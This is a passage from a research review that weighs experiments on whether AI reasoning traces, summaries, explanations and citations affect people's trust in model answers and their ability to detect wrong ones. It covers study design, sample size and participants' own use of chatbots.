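That experiment also revealed the AI's output in stages. The 27 participants first solved a puzzle alone and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, and finally they saw the explanation and could revise their answer again. The first stage measures what people can do unaided, the second measures the effect of the AI's answer, and the third measures what the explanation adds. If a study shows the answer and explanation together, an improvement might come entirely from the answer.

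Like any method that asks for an initial answer, this procedure changes the behaviour under study. People who have given an answer may defend it. For each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant adopted a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower. Participants have also decided twice before the explanation appears, so a record that would have swayed them at the outset may have little effect. The last stage also gives them another chance to think, so to attribute a change at that stage to the record, the researcher needs a second group that gets a placebo or just another look at the problem instead.

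### What must stay the same

If the groups see different answers, a difference in how often they detect errors may come from the answers rather than the reasoning records. Giving them answers of equal accuracy isn't enough, because some wrong answers are more believable than others, such as 60 ml compared with 600 ml. Palod and colleagues used the same model's answers throughout, and four of the eight problems were identical for every participant. Fernandes and colleagues had to use two models because GPT-5's full reasoning trace isn't available, so they kept only problems on which both models performed alike.

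Records with matched answers still differ in how they are written. A trace from a small open model may be harder to follow than a summary from a larger one, even if traces in general are not harder to follow than summaries. Palod and colleagues took their traces from DeepSeek R1, their summaries from GPT-4o-mini and their post-hoc explanations from DeepSeek V3, so the model changed along with the type of record. Lim and colleagues used one model throughout, but they acknowledge that length, wording and detail still varied because each format needed its own prompt.

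The content of the record is the hardest thing to hold constant, because a summary leaves things out. If parents catch fewer errors with a summary, it may be because the summary is short or because it omits the line about 20 mg per ml. Comparing two summaries of the same length, one with that line and one without, would separate these possibilities. To test layout alone, the experimenter can present the same six sentences as a numbered list and as a paragraph.

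The order of display matters because a reader who sees "60 ml" first may read the steps as support for it, while a reader who sees the steps first may form an opinion before seeing the answer. Fernandes and colleagues put the full trace before the answer to encourage people to think for themselves. Their summaries also came before the answer, but in the same message. The trace and summary groups differed in the model, the length of the record and the use of a button to hide the answer, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

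### Payment and attention

Palod and colleagues paid participants $3.00 for taking part and $0.25 for each correct judgement. Rejecting a wrong answer earned as much as accepting a right one, so the best policy was to accept any answer more likely to be right than wrong. A parent measuring out medicine should require more certainty than that, because accepting a wrong dose can do more harm than rejecting a right one.

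An experimenter can build this into the payment. Suppose accepting a right answer earns $0.25, accepting a wrong one loses $0.75 and rejecting earns nothing. Accepting pays off on average only if

p × 0.25 > (1 − p) × 0.75

where p is the chance that the answer is right. That holds when p is above 75%. Over eight answers, half of them wrong, a participant who accepts everything loses $2.00, so the experimenter would hand out at least that much at the start for people to keep or lose. Without a penalty of this kind, a study can't show how people behave when accepting an error is worse than missing a correct answer.

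Fernandes and colleagues promised a £0.40 bonus to participants who correctly estimated how many problems they had solved, and in the end paid it to everyone. That incentive suits a study of self-knowledge, but it gives people no extra reason to catch the model's mistakes.

Attention checks screen out people who click at random, but the rule for excluding participants must work the same way in every group. Uneven dropout can also bias the comparison. If long traces drive impatient people away, the ones who remain will be more careful than the answer-only group, and the effect of that care will be mistaken for an effect of the traces. A report should therefore say how many people started and finished in each group.

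### Participants who use chatbots themselves

A participant at home can paste the syrup question into a chatbot and get the answer, 50 ml. Suppose participants detect 40% of errors without the record and 50% with it, and that a fifth of each group consults a chatbot that catches every error. The detection rates rise to 52% and 60%, which reduces the record's measured benefit from ten percentage points to eight. If only the group without the record uses the chatbot, because it has less information to judge the answer by, the rates are 52% without the record and 50% with it, and the record appears useless. Palod and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes participants don't check answers with outside tools.

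How common AI use is among participants depends heavily on where they are recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, anyone who pasted at least once per open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants from Prolific, a site where academics recruit paid participants, and 83.7% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use it. The flagged cases are only suspected AI use, which Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm.

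Other estimates fall between the Prolific and Mechanical Turk figures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions in some of its laboratory's studies were evidently shaped by chatbots. But Xu and Malkin describe the 45% as an upper bound based on copying and pasting. The 2025 paper also cites a crowd-work experiment in which up to 24% of participants used a chatbot after being asked not to.

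Experiments on reasoning records are more vulnerable to participants using chatbots than a survey about drones is, because their questions have correct answers that a chatbot may know. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in these experiments. Most of Xu and Malkin's rules wouldn't catch someone who only clicks "accept" or "reject", because that person never pastes anything in. Counting how often people leave the page is a weak substitute because it produced many false positives and misses in their data. Screening out fast finishers doesn't work either, since the suspected chatbot users had a median time of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else. Fernandes and colleagues provided a button that copied each problem to make it easier to question the study's own AI, but the button would have made it just as easy to question another one.

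A newer worry is that AI agents can complete the whole study in place of human participants. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents take a survey 40 times each in January and February 2026. The cost per survey ranged from nothing beyond electricity to $1.81. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people.

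Estimates of how common such agents are vary widely. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. A news digest, *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), describes a Prolific analysis in which under 1% of about 4,800 responses on 12 platforms were probably written by AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, two of that analysis's authors work for Prolific, which sells access to participants, though an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous. Failing a test for AI doesn't prove that the participant was an agent, so the higher range may include careless humans.

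For now, participants who consult chatbots are probably the larger problem on a well-run platform. Researchers can ask participants not to use chatbots, ask at the end whether they did (making clear that admitting it won't reduce their pay), and ask for a written reason for each rejection. The written reason also shows whether the participant found the actual error. The best check is to supervise part of the sample, because a much lower detection rate in that group would suggest that the people at home had help.

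### How many people

Suppose an answer-only group would reject 40% of wrong answers and a record would raise this to 50%. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. The number of independent judgements of wrong answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

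Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 is z(97.5%) because the 5% risk is split over both directions, and 0.84 is z(80%). This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385.

Judgements by one person aren't independent, because a careful reader tends to catch more errors than a careless one. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between any two of those judgements is r, the researcher has to multiply the required number of judgements, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With four wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, which raises the requirement to 616 judgements per group, or 154 people. The 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot study should check.

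Showing each person more wrong answers reduces the required sample size only so much. With ten wrong answers each, the researcher still needs 108 people per group, and adding more can't lower that below 77.

Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each group. Cohen and colleagues had 20 per group in their two between-subjects experiments, and did no power analysis for them in advance. With 25 people per group judging four wrong answers each, and the same assumptions as before, the chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 50% is only about 20%. The observed difference would have to exceed 17 points to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would usually miss a ten-point benefit and would overestimate it whenever the result was significant. "No significant difference" in such a study is therefore very weak evidence that a record has no effect.

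Fernandes and colleagues used a power analysis to plan for 190 people per group, but they designed that analysis around how well people judge their own performance. A study meant to show that detection rose by more than false alarms did will need more people than the 154 above, because it must estimate both rates in both groups.

### Errors are a sample too

The calculation so far does not account for the choice of errors. If all 308 people judge the same four wrong answers, the study has a large sample of people but only four errors. The record might make one of them, such as a slip in division, obvious and not help people find the other three. Recruiting another thousand participants would measure the effect on those four answers more precisely, but would not show whether the record helps people find other errors.

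Suppose the benefit of the record averages ten points but varies from error to error with a standard deviation of ten points. With four wrong answers, the power of the 154-person design falls from 80% to under 40%. Preparing 40 wrong answers and giving each person four of them brings power back above 70% with no extra participants. Palod and colleagues partly did this by drawing half of each person's problems at random from a larger set.

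The analysis has to treat both people and answers as random samples from larger populations. One suitable model predicts whether a given person rejects a given answer:

z(chance of rejecting) = b₀ + b₁ × record + b₂ × wrong + b₃ × record × wrong + person + item

"Record" is 1 if the person sees a record, "wrong" is 1 if the answer is wrong, and each is 0 otherwise. The person term captures how ready someone is to reject answers in general, and the item term captures how suspicious an answer looks to everyone. A full version also lets the effect of the record differ from item to item. Leaving out these item terms will make the results look more certain than they are. For example, the regressions in the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues account for repeated answers from the same person but not for repeated use of the same puzzle.

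In signal detection terms, b₂ is the sensitivity (d′) of people without a record, and b₃ is the change in d′ with a record. In the earlier example of groups A and B, people without a record rejected 50% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, while people with a record rejected 30% and 20%. Ignoring the person and item terms, b₁ is −0.59 and b₃ is 0.06. Anyone who claims that a record helps people catch errors should be able to show that b₃ is reliably above zero.

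### What preregistration fixes

A study of reasoning records can easily measure ten outcomes, including trust, confidence, acceptance, detection, false alarms, localisation and time. If the record affects none of them and the outcomes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who picks the main outcome after seeing the data can therefore often report a chance result as an effect of the record.

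Preregistration means publishing the study plan before collecting data. The plan should state the main outcome and its predicted direction, the number of participants, when recruitment will stop, the rules for excluding people, and the statistical model. For a study of reasoning records, it should also state how to score participants who name the step after the faulty one and how to handle participants suspected of using a chatbot. Researchers can still run other analyses if they label the results as exploratory.

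Fernandes and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, including that traces and summaries would both improve accuracy over bare answers. Neither did, and because the prediction was on record, they couldn't claim they had expected this result. But preregistration only commits researchers to the design they chose, so it couldn't make up for the change of model between groups.

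## Do visible reasoning records make people more trusting and more confident?

People who see a reasoning record tend to trust the model a little more than people who see only its answer, and are more likely to believe the answer is right. There is much less evidence that records make people more confident in their own work.

### Trust with and without a record

The largest direct comparison is a preregistered experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 559 people solved ten law-school-style logic problems with a language model available in a chat window. Participants had to send the model at least one message about each problem. The model got five of the ten problems right, but participants weren't told which. At the end, they rated their trust in the AI and how interesting and exciting they had found it to use.

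| | Answer only (187 people) | Full trace (183) | Summary (189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and excitement (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people believed they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Confidence in own answers (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |

People who saw full traces or summaries trusted the AI significantly more than people who saw only answers (p = 0.030 for full traces and 0.011 for summaries), and the trace and summary groups did not differ significantly. The effect is modest. If trust scores follow a bell curve in each group, a random person who saw summaries would trust the AI more than a random person who saw only answers about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if summaries had no effect.

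The summary and answer-only groups make the cleaner comparison because both used GPT-5. The full-trace group's lower score of 5.46 can't be attributed to the traces alone, since that group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and saw the answer only if they chose to press a button. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped by giving people a chance to think first, but that doesn't account for the change of model.

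Even in the cleaner comparison, the summary group answered questions that the answer-only group didn't. After every problem, they rated how useful the reasoning was, whether it matched the answer and how confident it made them in the model. These thirty extra questions could have affected how they felt about the model by the end. There was also no placebo group, so the higher trust may have come from what the summaries said or simply from their being there.

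Citations are a simpler kind of record, and they seem to have a similar effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote answers of up to three sentences, shown with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small numeral that revealed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

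Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures only weakly support this. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. The effect of random citations was 0.27 points smaller, which put them 0.13 points above no citations. They report no test of this 0.13-point difference. The group sizes and the spread of ratings imply a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

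That standard error is too small, because the analysis treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people. If the correlation between two ratings by the same person were 0.2, the gain from relevant citations would still be significant, but at 0.4 it would be borderline.

The comparison of random with relevant citations is also weak because most participants couldn't tell them apart. They moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and in the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same. So few checks are unlikely to explain an average loss of 0.27 points, so part of that loss probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups. There is better support for the finding that citations raised trust among people who mostly never looked at where they led. However, answers with citations also took slightly longer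 to appear, which could have affected trust.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but participants chose whether to check, and people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its sources. Trust in later answers did not change significantly after a check, even when the citation was random. Participants asked whatever they liked, and the researchers did not score the answers for accuracy, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

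### Belief in the answer and confidence in oneself

A parent who reads the six-line syrup calculation could become more certain that the model is right, or more confident in their own decision to give 60 ml. Experimenters ask participants about the two separately, and the results differ.

The best evidence on the first comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which had people estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In the second experiment, 179 participants each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. The shortest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase stating the model's confidence. Others added a short explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

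People thought an answer was more likely to be right when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more likely still when the explanation was long. The evidence for the effect of length was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length had an effect as if it had none. The Bayes factor for a short explanation compared with none was over 100.

The explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and long explanations raised belief in both. Steyvers and colleagues used the probabilities that participants gave to calculate the area under the confidence curve, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference.

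In their first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. Everybody saw explanations, so the experiment can't show that explanations caused the overestimate. The researchers had also chosen questions from across the range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The experiment does show that the explanations failed to convey much of the information in the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

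People's confidence in their own answers changed much less. Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence among their three groups (p = 0.13), all of which believed they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group was the most overconfident only because it solved fewer problems, although Fernandes and colleagues write in places that traces inflated people's confidence in their performance. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

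People were overconfident even without a reasoning record. Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using the AI tended to be more confident (r = 0.33) and to overestimate their scores by more (r = 0.18). If an experimenter asks people whether they examined the reasoning critically, their answers may therefore reflect how confident they are more than how carefully they checked.

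### Correct reasoning and confident wording

Sun and colleagues tested whether trust rises only when the reasoning is good by changing the reasoning while keeping the answer the same. Each of their 68 participants saw six factual questions, each with a model's answer. Three answers came with correct reasoning and three with reasoning that contained a planted error. In each set of three, one record ended with a statement that the model was sure of its reasoning, one with a statement that it was unsure, and one with neither.

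| Average | Correct reasoning | Flawed reasoning | "Sure" | No statement | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.64 | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | 5.77 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| Answers accepted | 94% | 86% | 96% | 91% | 84% |

Readers' trust differed by 0.28 points between correct and flawed reasoning. A single sentence saying whether the system was "sure" or "unsure" made a larger difference (0.39 points), even though the researchers attached it equally to sound and flawed records. Both effects show up even in ratings of the system as a whole, although every participant used the same system throughout.

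Rejecting an answer with flawed reasoning is a false alarm when the answer is right, as in the Miami example, so the lower acceptance of such answers doesn't necessarily show good judgement. The experiment also had no answer-only group, so it can't show whether people trusted answers with flawed reasoning more than they would have trusted the answers alone.

Steyvers and colleagues found the same sensitivity to wording. People rated answers as more likely to be correct as the model's wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the phrase to the model's internal probability by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, participants' own answers to the questions did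 not become more accurate. Because this analysis selected from existing data, it is still unknown whether people would respond the same way to a system that chose its wording like this.

Confident wording is therefore useful if it depends on something that predicts accuracy and misleading otherwise, but a reader usually can't tell which is the case. A model could write "I have checked this dose carefully" under 60 ml as easily as under 50 ml.

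### From trust to reliance

Extra trust matters more if it changes people's decisions, which *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured directly. The 320 participants read facts about a person and decided either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw a post-hoc explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

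People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and the increase with extremely persuasive ones was smaller still. Marusich and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, that more persuasive explanations would produce more reliance. They suggest that participants may have found the extreme versions unconvincing, and their analysis found exaggerated and manipulative language in those texts. Neutral explanations seem to be enough to increase reliance, and strongly persuasive language may weaken the effect.

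Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), and neither did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, people with explanations followed wrong predictions more often than the prediction-only group did, and the increase was at least as large as for right predictions. That would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate AI did not significantly improve accuracy. The pattern needs a confirmatory test because the researchers looked for it after seeing the main results.

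The explanations also appeared word by word, and participants couldn't respond until the text was complete, so part of the difference in reliance could come from the wait. An equal delay in the prediction-only group would have ruled this out.

### Why would a record raise trust?

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the extra trust doesn't seem to have come mainly from participants checking the model's reasoning and finding it sound. If it had, the summary group should also have solved more problems than the answer-only group, and it didn't. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group did describe something like checking, saying that they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's. But 35% and 28%, respectively, said that they mainly took their answers from the model.

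Researchers have proposed several less flattering mechanisms, some much better tested than others. The effects of length and stated certainty have the firmest support, because experimenters deliberately varied each one. These experiments show that longer or more confident text raises belief, but not why.

One possibility is that people take ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign of truth or understanding. A parent who reads smoothly from line 1 to line 6 of the syrup calculation may feel that it makes sense without having tested any of it. Fernandes and colleagues favour this explanation, but they did not vary how readable the records were or measure how easily people read them. Some of their results fit it poorly. Full traces produced as much trust as summaries, although about one in ten full-trace participants complained that the text was too long or confusing,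 and overall usability ratings did not differ between the groups. A direct test would present the same six steps in clear and in clumsy wording and compare how much people trust each version.

Enjoyment of the AI has come closer to being properly tested as a reason people overestimate their own scores. Fernandes and colleagues examined whether enjoyment or trust in the AI accounted for the overestimates. Both kinds of record raised both ratings. When the researchers analyzed the two ratings together, people who enjoyed the system more overestimated their scores by more (p = 0.007), while trust had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.13).

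This result is about how people judge their own performance, and it doesn't explain why they trusted the AI more. It is also a correlation, since the study didn't randomly vary how enjoyable the system was, and people may enjoy themselves more because they believe they are doing well. Summaries may not have increased overestimation at all, because the summary group's overestimate was only 0.22 problems larger than the answer-only group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55).

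People may also treat visible effort as a sign of competence, and take a long record to mean that the model was thorough. The finding on length by Steyvers and colleagues is compatible with this, but a longer explanation also offers more reasons and more familiar facts, either of which could raise belief. Sun and colleagues came closest to varying apparent effort alone. They showed one group the reasoning only after a pause that was longer for longer reasoning, which might have looked like thinking time. The pause made no significant difference to trust, but the group had only 22 people. None of these experiments showed all readers the same record and varied only how long they were told the model had worked on it.

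Ding and colleagues suggest that citations increase trust through social proof, the tendency to accept what others appear to endorse. Readers would take a citation number after a sentence as a sign that an outside source agrees with it. Their experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that people trust an answer more if they could check it, whether or not they do. Readers may also be more trusting when they already agree with the model's conclusion, since they have less reason to question the steps.

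### When higher trust is justified

A defender of reasoning records could accept these findings but deny that they show a problem. Fernandes and colleagues used problems that the model got wrong half the time, and Steyvers and colleagues used questions nearly as hard. If a model is right 95% of the time, people who doubt its answers will mostly be doubting correct ones, so they would benefit from trusting it more. After reading the reasoning, participants in the Fernandes study rated their confidence in the model's answers at about 77 out of 100. That is far too high for a model that is right half the time, but it would be too low for one that is right 95% of the time.

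The results of Marusich and colleagues give this reply some support. Of the people who saw just the AI's prediction, only 30% were more accurate than the AI. The other 70% would have done at least as well by always following its prediction.

As in the earlier example of 100 answers, following a mostly accurate AI more often can raise people's accuracy even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. The gain may be too small for an experiment of this size to detect. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by only two points. If they instead follow right predictions three points more often and wrong ones seven points more often, a 2.1-point gain and a 2.1-point loss cancel out. The exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests the second pattern but does not rule out the first.

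The reply also holds only if people initially trusted the model too little and the model is highly accurate on the questions they ask. A model can be right 95% of the time overall but far less often on unusual or difficult questions, which people are least able to check. These experiments provide no evidence that a fluent explanation raises trust less on hard questions than on easy ones.

Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the model's answers were to be right, and these estimates can be compared with the model's actual accuracy. If people give a set of answers an average probability of 80% but the model got only 55% of them right, they overestimated it, and a reasoning record that raised their estimate would have increased the error. Trust scores don't allow this comparison because no point on the scale corresponds to a rate of being right, so they can't show whether an increase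 in trust is deserved.

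## Do reasoning records help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Reasoning records sometimes help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence is limited and partly contradictory. Cohen and colleagues found that short explanations raised people's scores on law-school logic questions by 24 percentage points. Fernandes and colleagues tested nine times as many people per group on the same kind of question and found that summaries of a model's reasoning made no difference. Palod and colleagues concluded that reasoning traces persuade readers without informing them, but the study's figures weakly suggest that the traces do inform readers.

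### Explanations before reasoning models

Until about 2020, the case for explaining an AI's recommendations rested on studies in which the AI alone was more accurate than either the people or the best team of person and AI. People in those studies made better decisions when they saw the AI's explanations. But when the AI is more accurate, explanations can improve decisions just by leading people to agree with it more often.

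*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so agreeing with it blindly would not improve their accuracy. To do better than the AI, they had to know when to overrule it. On three sets of tasks, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. Explanations did not increase that gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

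Language models raised the same problem in a new form, because their explanations are fluent prose about the subject itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims with help from either a language model or a search engine. The model judged each claim and explained its verdict, and people relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages that a search finds, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

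Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations again made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Readers who don't know the subject can use an inconsistency as a warning, since noticing that two sentences conflict takes less knowledge than working out which one is false.

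People may accept more wrong answers and still get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, if their acceptance of right answers rises by more. The recent experiments report acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers.

### Judging answers to problems one can't solve

Palod and colleagues had 125 people each judge a model's answers to eight hard exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and the other four groups each also saw a different kind of record.

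The table gives the results, along with sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). Palod and colleagues don't report these last two measures, but both can be calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What the group saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers judged rightly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
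| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers than the answer-only group, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Their d′ was the highest of the five groups, slightly above that of the group with arguments for and against, which Palod and colleagues single out as the only one to improve discrimination. The results for traces contradict Palod and colleagues' claim that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance regardless of whether the answer is correct.

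The description fits the one-sided arguments a little better, because people who read them also accepted more wrong answers than the answer-only group did (58.0% against 54.2%). But they accepted 13.6 points more of the correct answers, and their d′ was also higher.

Palod and colleagues also write that only arguments for and against reduced false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, below the answer-only level. But their table shows a reduction with every kind of record, from 47.3% with the answer only to between 40.9% and 43.9%. They suggest that the answer-only figure was so high because those participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That may be true, but records are supposed to help people in that situation.

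Traces and two-sided arguments had different effects on response bias, which is people's overall willingness to accept answers. People who saw traces became more willing to accept them, while people who saw arguments for and against stayed about as cautious as the answer-only group. Compared with the trace group, the two-sided group accepted 7.3 points fewer correct answers and 7.1 points fewer wrong ones.

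Which of the two is better depends on how often answers are wrong and how much harm it does to accept a wrong one. When half of all answers are wrong, as in the experiment, the two-sided arguments are better if accepting a wrong answer does even slightly more harm than accepting a right one does good. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, the extra caution would lose about nine correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. That could still be worthwhile for questions about a child's medicine, but probably not for trivia questions.

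#### How much of this is noise?

Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points. If all the judgements were independent, the interval for the difference in d′ between the trace and answer-only groups would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. The study is therefore consistent with either a large benefit from traces or no benefit. When all four kinds of record are pooled, people who saw a record judged 59% of answers correctly, against 53% for those who saw none, but chance could also explain that difference.

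The largest difference is in how often people accepted correct answers with and without a trace. It would be statistically significant if every judgement were independent (p ≈ 0.03), but not if each person's judgements had a correlation of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.08), as assumed in the earlier calculation of sample sizes. This study alone therefore does not firmly establish even that traces are persuasive.

The appendix does report significance tests. Palod and colleagues fitted regressions that allow for differences between people and between problems, and compared every group with the one that read arguments for and against. Two of the results on judgement were significant:

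- The answer-only group had 28% lower odds of judging an answer rightly (p = 0.032).
- People who read only an argument for the answer had 73% higher odds of accepting a wrong one (p = 0.017).

The trace group did not differ significantly from the two-sided group on either measure. The two groups had nearly identical odds of judging an answer correctly (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93), so in the regression where the two-sided group outperformed the answer-only group, the trace group did so by about the same amount. Palod and colleagues report no direct test of the trace group against the answer-only group.

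There is also reason to doubt the two significant results. The appendix also compares the percentages directly, and there the two-sided group's 7.3-point lead over the answer-only group has an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The standard error in the regression is about a quarter smaller than 200 independent judgements per group would produce, although allowing for differences between people and problems normally makes the standard error of such an odds ratio larger.

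#### How could a trace help someone who can't follow it?

The results differed by how well participants said they knew each problem.

| Answers judged rightly | "I know the answer immediately" | Might solve it with time | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
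| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who claimed to know the answer did best with no record or with a summary. They could compare the AI's answer with the one they had already given, and a page of working or a list of objections may only have distracted them. But few people claimed to know an answer. The 63.6% for traces could come from as few as 11 judgements and the 61.5% for two-sided arguments from as few as 13, so the first column is weak evidence.

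The last column is more surprising. People who said they couldn't solve a problem were wrong more often than right when they saw only the answer, but did better with every kind of record. The trace group did best, at 58.9%. Probably few of these readers found a mistake in several paragraphs of calculus.

Participants may have reacted to how the trace looked. A trace that leads to a wrong answer may contain more hesitation, changes of approach or muddled reasoning, and a reader can notice these without following the mathematics. The helpfulness ratings slightly support this. The published percentages imply that 56% of answers were wrong when participants called the trace unhelpful, and 45% when they called it helpful. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it is a weak signal, and participants relied on it far too much, accepting answers more than twice as often when they found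 the trace helpful.

A reader who judges traces in this way is guessing that a confused trace means a wrong answer, which works only when the two go together. The six steps that lead to 60 ml of syrup are short and tidy, so a parent who relied on appearance would wrongly accept them.

The arguments for and against an answer may help in a different way, because readers can tell right answers from wrong ones if the second model tends to raise specific objections to wrong answers and only vague ones to right answers. Palod and colleagues did not analyse the arguments to find out whether it does, but they print an example for an integral that the model had solved correctly. The case against the answer lists mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve a result, without identifying any in the solution. For the syrup question, a similarly vague objection would be that the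 parent may have read the wrong line on the bottle. A useful, specific objection would be that 120 mg in 5 ml is 24 mg per ml, not 20.

The records that participants found most helpful were not the ones with which they judged answers best. When asked whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. Yet a second model, which had no part in reaching the answer, wrote the one-sided arguments, and the traces were the only text that the first model wrote while working out the answer.

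### Explanations of visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues studied this question with puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and pick the missing shape from eight options. In the staged experiment, 27 students saw explanations in the form of three or four lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one half of the session and a heatmap for a different AI system in the other. The heatmap was made by covering small patches of the picture in turn and measuring how much each one affected the system's score for its chosen answer.

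The students' accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the prediction and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not make them more accurate.

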